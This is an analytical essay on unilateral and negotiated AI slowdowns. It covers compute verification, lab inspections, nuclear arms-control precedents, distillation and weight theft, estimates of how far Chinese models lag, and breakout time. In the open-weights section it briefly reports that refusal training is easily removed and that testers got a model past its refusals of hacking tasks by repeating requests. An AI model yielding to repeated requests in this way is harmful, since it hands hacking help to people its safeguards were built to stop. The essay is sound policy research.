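Monitoring tools can check only the chips that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic, explicitly does not cover undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assumes that governments would first gather chips into monitored facilities. A government could order this at home, but a country that slowed alone could not make its rivals do the same.

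Visits to data centres need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as possible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Export control officials already visit sites to check where chips have gone, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Audits of the computing power that cloud companies rent out would be new. That paper suggests developing such checks for export controls first and using them later for AI agreements. This seems sensible because governments have a reason to pay for them now.

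### Full access for a rival's inspectors

The most drastic proposal avoids the technical problems by giving up secrecy. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, calls for "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. They could also question staff and use AI to search the records for signs of a violation.

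Rival countries have never tried this kind of inspection. It would probably make a large forbidden training run at a known company very hard to hide, since many companies already record much of what their staff do. Choussat and Khoja recognise that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that states can already steal most of them through spies and cyberattacks.

That argument may be too convenient. An inspector with full access would legally learn nearly all of a company's secrets, while a spy only sometimes gets some of them and risks being caught. Better security could make theft harder, but it could not protect secrets from people the company has to let in. The two countries would accept the plan most easily if they were already level, or if both feared AI enough to care less about who was ahead.

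Choussat and Khoja think that if AI had begun to cause serious instability, the United States could unilaterally slow its own companies and offer China a reciprocal audit, which China would have a strong incentive to accept. The offer would be more believable from a country that had already slowed, but China might prefer to refuse and catch up.

### Does one hidden breach make a pause meaningless?

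Sceptics of a joint slowdown argue that China could fake the readings of any monitoring system that protected its secrets, and that a reliable system would take years to develop. Until then, they say, only honest countries would slow down.

Baker argues that the history of nuclear arms control supports "qualified optimism". Treaties cover the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests, and the strongest verification system for each of these three kinds of treaty has had no known major failure. These systems all grew out of weaker ones, some of which failed badly. IAEA inspectors at first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

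Baker thinks the main difficulties with AI could fall to levels that states managed with nuclear weapons if engineers and governments prepare. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete system with enough legal power to expand quickly.

Few states have seriously tested the strongest nuclear verification systems, so the nuclear record is less reassuring than it sounds. Baker's argument also covers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and he acknowledges that algorithms and data are harder to track. Neither preparation was complete by late 2026. Sensors had worked on a single chip, and the closest thing to an initial verification system was a mix of voluntary evaluators and export checks.

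Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. If they are right, such a project would fall outside the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe expect AI agreements to fail. Their description might fit a secret government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't fit the frontier companies of 2026, which automate their own research with models much like those they sell.

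Automation also makes small breaches more dangerous. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch the most important ones. AI systems that do this research would be much harder to track, because anyone who has the weights can copy them, but inspectors can monitor their work without invading anyone's privacy. Scher also expects a legal ban to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

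A determined state could hide some research, as the sceptics say, but a pause could still be meaningful because a small hidden team would normally progress much more slowly than an industry with millions of chips. Coe and Vaynman's model also shows that monitoring never has to be perfect. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month, they have a 72 per cent chance of finding it within a year. That might be good enough if the project would take three years to become dangerous, but not if it would take three months.

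### Watching rivals without their help

This dispute is mainly about agreements. A country that slows alone has less to verify, because its rivals have made no promises to break. It needs to know how far behind its rivals are and how fast they are moving.

Released models are a source of evidence that arms controllers never had. American researchers can download many of the best Chinese models and test them. But a released model shows only the minimum its developer can do. To learn about unreleased models, a government has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and insiders who share what they know. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence work is the only method on their list that a state may be able to use without the other side's consent.

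Suppose a country believes it is eight months ahead and develops AI at half speed while its rival continues at full speed. It loses half a month of its lead every month, so the rival catches up after 16 months. If the rival has an unreleased model three months ahead of its best public one, the real lead is only five months and will be gone after ten. A cautious government that could not rule this out would have to plan for ten months. Reliable intelligence that no such model existed would let it develop at half speed for six months longer, even without any agreement from the rival.

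## How quickly do rivals get what the leader makes?

When a leader slows down, a rival may slow down too, because some of the rival's progress may come from copying the leader. That share depends on how easily the technology spreads. Governments spent decades trying to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and they succeeded more than their record of keeping secrets would suggest.

### Nuclear secrecy

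The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data for all information about making atomic weapons and fissile material. Government information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person was a private scientist who had never seen an official file. It stayed secret until the government chose to release it. The act even stopped the US from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs.

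Efforts to protect the first American bomb design came too late. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked. He later ran a network of suppliers that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

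Even without spies, basic knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb was hard to contain. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from published sources, and they produced a credible design in less than three years.

But the design was a small part of the cost. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb programme, with more than four-fifths going to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Even with the design information from Fuchs, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own plants. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design from Khan's network, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

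A shortage of chips similarly limits what a follower in AI can do with a copied idea. But the follower can also copy the finished model, because it is a file.

### Published methods

AI research used to be unusually open. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and anyone could build on it immediately.

The leading American companies now publish much less about how they train their models. This slows competitors, but a competitor that knows something is possible can look for its own way to do it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and described how it had trained the model. By the measure in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*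 (2026), R1 was 130 days behind the American frontier.

Employees who change jobs also carry unpublished methods with them. A rival still has to make the methods work at scale, which takes skilled staff and many chips.

### Open weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can start using the model the same day. The only real delay is the company's decision to publish. The developer cannot then monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Users can also easily remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes they only need to repeat the request a few times, as the institute's testers did when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of their hacking tasks.

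Releasing model weights openly mainly spreads the rivals' work to everyone else. It does little to pass the leader's work to its closest rivals, because the strongest American models are not open. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A government that slows its companies to keep such abilities away from criminals will succeed only if open-weight developers slow down as well.

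### Distillation

To distil a model, a company sends it large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Many companies do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The controversy is about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

Rivals use the stronger model to write training examples, show its reasoning step by step, clean up their data, and grade their own model's attempts at hard problems, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading is the least like copying, because the weaker model produces its own solutions and the stronger one only marks them.

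Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An outside researcher estimated that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The worked examples used to train R1 came to about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS exaggerates when it says that each company's share would exceed this by orders of magnitude. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is still a great deal of data.

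Distillation can start as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so if the allegation is true, collecting the data and training on it took no longer than that.

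American companies try to stop distillation by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. But the copiers buy access through resellers, who mix their questions with those of ordinary customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Cloud companies that resell American models may have promised their customers not to share data with the developer, in which case the developer cannot see what those customers ask.

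A developer can prevent distillation almost entirely by keeping a model off the market, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos, but then it earns much less from the model.

### Theft

Stealing the weights may be the fastest route. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight. Citing a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, he says the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

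The weights of a large model can fill more than a terabyte, so a company can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves its network and looking for unusual transfers. The thief also needs a lot of chips to run the model for many users, and stolen weights soon go out of date because they do not show how to build the next model.

Research secrets are useful for longer and harder to guard. A valuable training method may be simple enough for an employee to remember. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

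### How far behind are the followers?

Outsiders cannot test unreleased models, so most researchers estimate the American lead by measuring how far open-weight models trail the best closed models available to the public. This is a reasonable substitute because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

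Most other estimates are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a gap of about eight months between American and Chinese models. Further estimates come from Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
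|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores on one index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Overall scores on its own index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, with some unpublished tests | 8 months |
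| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. CAISI committed to its choice of tests before it saw the results, which reduces the risk that an American agency would favour tests that Chinese models fail.

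The size of the lead can also depend on the skill being measured. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat the best American models at designing web pages and apps, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

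The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and Moonshot had been selling access to it since late October. Over several years, tests become too easy and all good models look equal on them, so SemiAnalysis compares models only on tests from their own period.

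In 2026 the best public Chinese models were probably three to eight months behind the best public American ones. The lead in unreleased models could be longer or shorter.

### Do followers slow when the leader slows?

Such short lags support two opposite conclusions. One is that if China is only a few months behind, it will soon build whatever American companies decline to build, and the United States will have given up its lead for nothing. The AI Futures Project concludes instead that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse models and methods to steal.

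The hydrogen bomb is a precedent for the first view. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised the American government not to develop it, but President Truman went ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. The Soviet scientists also did not depend on copying, since the first thermonuclear device they tested, in 1953, was their own design.

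A toy model makes the disagreement about AI more precise. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let a month of progress be what the leader achieves in a month at full speed, so that at full speed it makes 12 months of progress a year. Call the leader's actual speed g. The follower makes h months of progress a year by its own efforts. It also gains by copying, and the further behind it is, the more there is to copy:

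follower's speed = h + k × gap,

where k is how quickly it copies. The gap stops changing when both move at the same speed, which happens when

gap = (g − h) / k.

Suppose h is 6 and k is 1. When the leader moves at its full speed of 12, the gap settles at 6 months. If the leader slows to 9, the follower also slows to 9 and the gap shrinks to 3 months. The leader loses half its lead, but AI advances a quarter more slowly in both countries. If the leader slows to 6, its lead disappears, and if it slows further, the follower overtakes it.

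If h is 10, the gap at full speed is only 2 months, and it disappears when the leader slows to 10. The leader has little room to slow because the follower hardly depends on the leader.

Knowing the size of the gap is not enough to tell these cases apart. A gap of 6 months is consistent with very different followers:

| Follower's own progress (h) | Speed of copying (k) | Gap if the leader slows to 9 | Speed at which the lead disappears |
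|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 months | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 months | 6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | None | 9 |
| 10 | 0.33 | None; the follower overtakes | 10 |

A steady lag, such as the one between open and closed models, doesn't prove that the followers depend on the leader, because they might have started later and be working at the same speed.

The model also shows that followers would take time to slow down. With h at 6 and k at 1, a follower would still make 10.9 months of progress in the first year after the leader slowed to 9 months a year, because it would still have a backlog to copy. A short pause would mainly reduce the leader's lead.

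### Evidence on h and k

Nobody has measured either number. To find out how much distillation improves a Chinese model, researchers would have to train the model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not show how much distillation helped. Chinese models do best in science and programming, perhaps because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese companies concentrate on what they can sell.

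Parrack offers a rough way to estimate h. He thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A Chinese company working without American help would then make about 6.3 months of progress a year, close to the 6 in the example. This estimate depends on a guess about how much additional chips speed up research, but Bogaart and colleagues also report a large gap in compute, with 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

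The NSA, CISA and FBI imply that h is low. They describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies may have secret evidence for this claim, but some of what they published is careless. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, although GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The scale of the campaigns is stronger evidence that copying is useful, since companies under heavy competition would hardly spend so much on something that did not work. But the scale doesn't show what the companies could do without copying.

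The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to the company's own inventions, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way for the model to keep track of long texts. Distilling K3's answers would not give a rival inventions like these.

The nearest thing so far to an experiment came next, when American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. For about two months, Chinese companies released no new flagship models, and many people took this as proof that those companies had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which narrowed the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on one index. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models are all products of distillation.

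It probably rules out the extreme view that h is close to zero. But Moonshot may have collected its data before the defences improved, or found a way round them, and two months is not an unusually long time between major models. The gap in hacking skills has not changed much either. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports new tests in which Moonshot's model, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

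If the United States slowed down, h might also change. It could rise if researchers moved to Chinese companies, or if Chinese models became good enough to do more of the research themselves. It could also rise if the Chinese government invested more in catching up. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost anything a person can). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that China can accept being one or two years behind if it is quicker to put AI into robots, drones and weapons. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, however, and DeepSeek's founder has named general intelligence as its goal.

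The leader has more control over k. If the leader slowed from 12 to 9 and halved the speed of copying, the gap in the example would stay at 6 months and the follower would slow to 9 immediately. Parrack argues that pacing would give American companies time to improve their security. Anthropic thinks democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if governments restricted China's access to chips and disrupted distillation, though the company would also profit from weaker competition.

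The timing of releases also affects how quickly rivals can copy the leader, because they can distil only models they can access. A company that kept its best models private for longer would slow copying even if its own research continued at full speed. If it instead slowed its research but sold every new model immediately, followers could still distil whatever progress it made.

A trial slowdown would in principle show how much followers depend on the leader, but a short one would be hard to interpret. In the example with h at 6 and k at 1, the follower's average speed over the first six months would fall only from 12 to 11.4. That is far too small a drop to detect with tests whose results differ by several months.

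## Can a country that has slowed start again in time?

If a country slows down and no rival follows, it can go back to full speed. How much it loses by having slowed then depends on how quickly it can resume and whether it can make up the lost ground. Governments have long estimated the comparable speed for nuclear weapons, called breakout time, though usually for other countries' weapons.

Rivals want a state's breakout time to be long so they can react, but a state that has given up a weapon on its own may prefer it to be short in case it needs the weapon after all. After the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories had orders to stay ready to resume testing within two to three years.

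### What South Africa took apart and what it kept

On 26 February 1990 de Klerk gave written orders to dismantle six finished bombs and an incomplete seventh. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge, recalls that the plant that enriched the uranium had already closed and that work on the first bomb began in July. Technicians removed the uranium, melted it, cast it into ingots and returned it to the state's nuclear research centre at Pelindaba. The last of it arrived in September 1991.

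De Klerk later told parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Stumpf's dates put the end of dismantlement about two months after it joined. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the IAEA, reports that the bombs stayed in storage until 1993, intact except for their uranium. South Africa kept them in case it wanted to restart the programme. Engineers then cut up the gun barrels, which would have fired one piece of uranium into another, but stored many other parts.

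According to South African History Online, the government also destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents, reportedly to stop a later government from rebuilding the bombs. Kelley found that the destruction was incomplete, because the engineers paid little attention to computer programs or the research centre's own files and kept full manufacturing records for every bomb as evidence for outsiders. Somchem, the munitions factory where the work had begun, still had the equipment, software and experienced staff to start a new programme quickly.

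South Africa also kept the uranium, which had been the hardest part to make. Carnegie Endowment (2004) put the stock at about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and 55 kilograms at 80 per cent enrichment. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each bomb had contained 50 to 60 kilograms, so this was enough for six or seven more. About 220 kilograms remained in 2015, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*. President Obama had twice asked South Africa to give up weapons-usable uranium, but it refused, citing commercial uses such as medical isotopes and saying it had no wish to build a bomb again.

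Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long South Africa would have taken to rebuild a bomb. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a state can turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days if everything else is ready. South Africa was close to that position until 1993, so it could probably have reassembled a bomb within weeks. After 1993 it would have needed new barrels and a new workshop, which might have taken several months or a year. A weapon that was safe to handle could have taken longer, since Kelley found that a safety defect kept the original programme from completing any usable bombs between 1982 and 1988.

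### How inspectors checked the record

South Africa's first declaration to the IAEA, in October 1991, listed its nuclear material but did not mention the bombs, because the treaty did not require the country to describe past programmes. Inspectors tried to check whether the list was complete by comparing the natural uranium that had gone into the enrichment plant with what had come out. Most of the output was waste, held in more than 270 cylinders, which together contained far more uranium-235, the isotope bombs need, than the enriched uranium did. Nobody had measured the uranium-235 in the waste precisely, so an error of a few per cent could have hidden enough for a bomb.

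In September 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported "apparent discrepancies" in South Africa's figures, according to Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Six months later De Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, which gave the inspectors a history to check the figures against. They visited the programme's sites three times in 1993, interviewed staff and supervised the destruction of two shafts dug for nuclear tests. By September they were satisfied about the highly enriched uranium. They also set up measures to detect a restart early, and inspected the main sites again in 2004.

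The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, even though the government had been unusually open. By then the agency had lost most of its records of the 1993 visits, and a file clerk had destroyed some of the rest. It would be harder for an AI company to prove it had deleted a model, because a copy of the weights fits on a few disks.

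### Iran's one-year margin

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from an estimated two to three months. A year would give other countries time to notice and respond. The target covered only the uranium, and Iran would have needed more time to build the bomb itself.

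The calculation behind such targets uses a quantity called separative work, which measures the effort of enrichment:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the masses of enriched product, waste and original feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent, making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 90 per cent takes the following work:

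| Enrichment reached | Uranium left to process | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 units | 0% |
| 3.67% (limit in the 2015 deal) | 27 kg | 124 units | 64% |
| 5% (typical power station fuel) | 19 kg | 137 units | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Most of the enrichment work comes early, when the centrifuges have the most material to process. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67 per cent enrichment, they have removed seven-eighths of the original material as waste.

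The IAEA counts about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent as enough for one bomb. Before the nuclear deal, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 working centrifuges, each of which did roughly 0.9 units of enrichment work a year. It would have needed about two and a half months to produce that much. The deal left it with 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment and about 200 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 per cent, which lengthened the time to just under a year. Both times are close to the official estimates.

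President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, and by 2023 American officials thought it could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

### How quickly AI work could resume

An AI developer that stops training has much less to rebuild, because it still has its chips, staff and weights. Developers save copies of a model throughout training because chips often fail, and they can resume from the latest copy. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, or nearly eight a day. A company that had moved chips from research to serving customers could take them back within days if it was willing to disappoint those customers, though preparing a new large run might take weeks.

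The halts of 2026, such as OpenAI's in July, were short. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. This stopped people from using the models but did not stop research on new ones. Still, it suggests that even a government order can be brief.

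Resuming would take longer after a deeper slowdown. If a company cancelled its chip orders or stopped building data centres, it might need a year or more to replace them. A country that wants to be able to change its mind should therefore limit how companies use their chips but let them keep buying more.

A country risks little by trying a slowdown that it can so easily undo. Slowing down may even save time, because accidents also cause delays. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace could bring progress as quickly as rushing, or more quickly. That is possible, but nobody can know in advance how many setbacks a slower pace would prevent.

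### What rivals learn from a step that is easy to undo

The drawback of a step that is easy to reverse is that it gives rivals little evidence of what the country will do next. Suppose a rival thinks a country is equally likely to be sincere about slowing down or to be planning to speed up again as soon as it can. If 90 per cent of sincere countries would take a certain step, and 60 per cent of insincere ones would too, seeing the step should raise the rival's confidence that the country is sincere only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the step were so hard to reverse that only 10 per cent of insincere countries would take it, the rival's confidence should rise to 90 per cent.

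South Africa took some steps that were hard to reverse. Besides the test shafts, it gave up its long-range missiles, and by about 1994 the pits where it had cast large rocket motors were partly filled with concrete and could produce only small ones. A country that slowed its AI companies could similarly cancel chip orders, delete unreleased models or pass a law that would be hard to repeal. All of these would also make it harder to resume if a rival pulled ahead, so a country acting alone has to choose between keeping the option to resume and convincing others that it will not use it.

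### Restarting is not the same as catching up

A developer that slows down and then resumes full speed is still behind where it would have been. In September 2026 the *Washington Post* columnist Marc Thiessen quoted Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, as arguing that a country may never recover a lost lead in AI, because better AI builds better AI. The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate* takes the same view: "Falling behind may mean never catching up."

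The arithmetic shows why this worries people. If METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles every 3.6 months, then a developer that halts for six months falls behind by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

When the rival's model has a horizon of 27 hours, the model of the country that slowed has one of about 8.5 hours. If both then progress along the same path, the lag stays at six months. But the same lag can become more serious as AI improves. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, a country six months behind has a horizon one-tenth as long as its rival's. A six-month lag could be decisive near the point where AI can do all the work of building its successors, and this is where Brose's argument is strongest.

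The argument also assumes that the trailing developer cannot copy the leader, buy more chips or find a better method. Developers have caught up before. Google seemed to have fallen well behind OpenAI after ChatGPT came out in 2022, yet in the spring of 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro led several public rankings. But people still did most of the research then, so this is only weak evidence about a time when AI does most of it.

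Even the factor of 3.2 is not a measure of economic or military disadvantage. It compares the lengths of tasks, and what a country loses depends on which tasks matter. With the simplified formula for METR's measure and b set to 1, the two models would succeed at these rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Model with a 27-hour horizon | Model with an 8.5-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 89% |
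| 8 hours | 77% | 52% |
| 100 hours | 21% | 8% |

The weaker model is almost as good on short tasks. It is much worse on the longest ones, but even the stronger model usually fails at those. A country also needs factories, energy and engineers to turn either model's work into goods or weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why commentators treat models as decisive while neglecting manufacturing, alliances and logistics. How much a small advantage matters may depend on the field. A slightly better model adds little to a shipyard's output, but in hacking it may find a flaw that a rival's model misses.

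### How much of a lead a country can spend

The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down alone. "Burning a lead" means slowing only as far as it can without falling behind, while "dropping out of the race" means slowing even though others will overtake it. Brose's objection applies mainly to dropping out.

A speaker at the Freeman Spogli Institute's 2026 event *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* estimated the American lead at six to nine months, and thought it might be about 18 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models. On the first estimate, a six-month halt would use up most or all of the lead, while halving the speed of research for six months would use up only three months of it.

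A rival with far fewer chips would take longer to catch up. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If better methods were the rival's only source of progress, and it had a tenth of a paused leader's computing power, it would draw level after

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about 53 months. This estimate is uncertain because the compute needed could halve as often as every 5 months or as slowly as every 14, and AI that helps with research could shorten the halving time. Carlsmith also expects methods to improve more slowly if fewer people work on them with fewer chips.

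Carlsmith favours preparing to restrain AI, but accepts that restraint could let authoritarian states gain ground on democracies and, in the extreme case, achieve permanent military and economic dominance. He criticises other supporters of restraint for being too reluctant to admit this risk. Being able to restart within a week would be of little use to a country that could not tell it was falling behind until too late.

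### A pause measured by breakout time

A proposal published online in September 2026 would apply the idea behind the Iran deal to an international AI pause. Regulators would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous AI, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The author would be content with one year of real warning but thinks any estimate could be badly wrong, and so would aim for three years because aiming for one might leave only four months.

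The author believes that full self-improvement may be only one or two years away, so companies would have to delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 to meet the target. Regulators could let companies keep stronger models if they allowed each company fewer chips, and they would lower the limits further if somebody leaked a better training method.

The more a country limits chips, the less it has to limit models. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 270 hours, ten times the best public figure in November 2026. At full speed, AI would reach that point in a year. To have a two-year margin without any limit on chips, regulators would have to go back to models with a horizon of about 2.7 hours, roughly where the frontier stood in 2025. If limits on chips halved the speed of progress, regulators could keep the November models and still have two years.

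Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. A country that has reached 20 per cent has done 90 per cent of the work, which is why the Iran deal limited stocks of uranium that was not enriched enough for a bomb. Nuclear breakout time therefore shrinks faster than enrichment levels suggest, much as the proposal warns could happen with AI. The proposal says that nuclear progress, unlike AI progress, is linear because every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work, but that is true only of successive batches made in the same way from the same starting material. The real difference is that AI can help to build better AI, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone to design better centrifuges.

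The target makes sense for an agreement, where each side needs warning if the other cheats. A country that adopted it alone would lose its ability to respond quickly while its rivals kept theirs.

### When new chips make the restart abrupt

If a halt covers research but not chip purchases, the developer restarts with more chips than it had before. Carlsmith warns that such "overhangs" could harm a society that has not had time to adapt.

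The effect can be large. Suppose again that progress depends only on the total computing power spent on capabilities research, and that a company's supply grows 2.8-fold a year. If it halts for a year at a time when some dangerous ability is a year away, it will reach that ability T years from the start of the halt, where

2.8^T − 2.8 = 2.8 − 1.

T is about 1.5, so the company makes a year's progress in the six months after it restarts. The year-long halt delays the ability by only half a year.

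This helps a country worried about catching up, because the country recovers half of the lost time. But it also halves the delay the country wanted for safety and leaves people less time to notice problems in each new model. A government could make the jump less abrupt by releasing chips to researchers gradually. The jump would also be smaller if researchers needed time to think and run experiments in sequence, because chips that sat idle during the pause cannot make up for the lost time.

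### What nobody can undo

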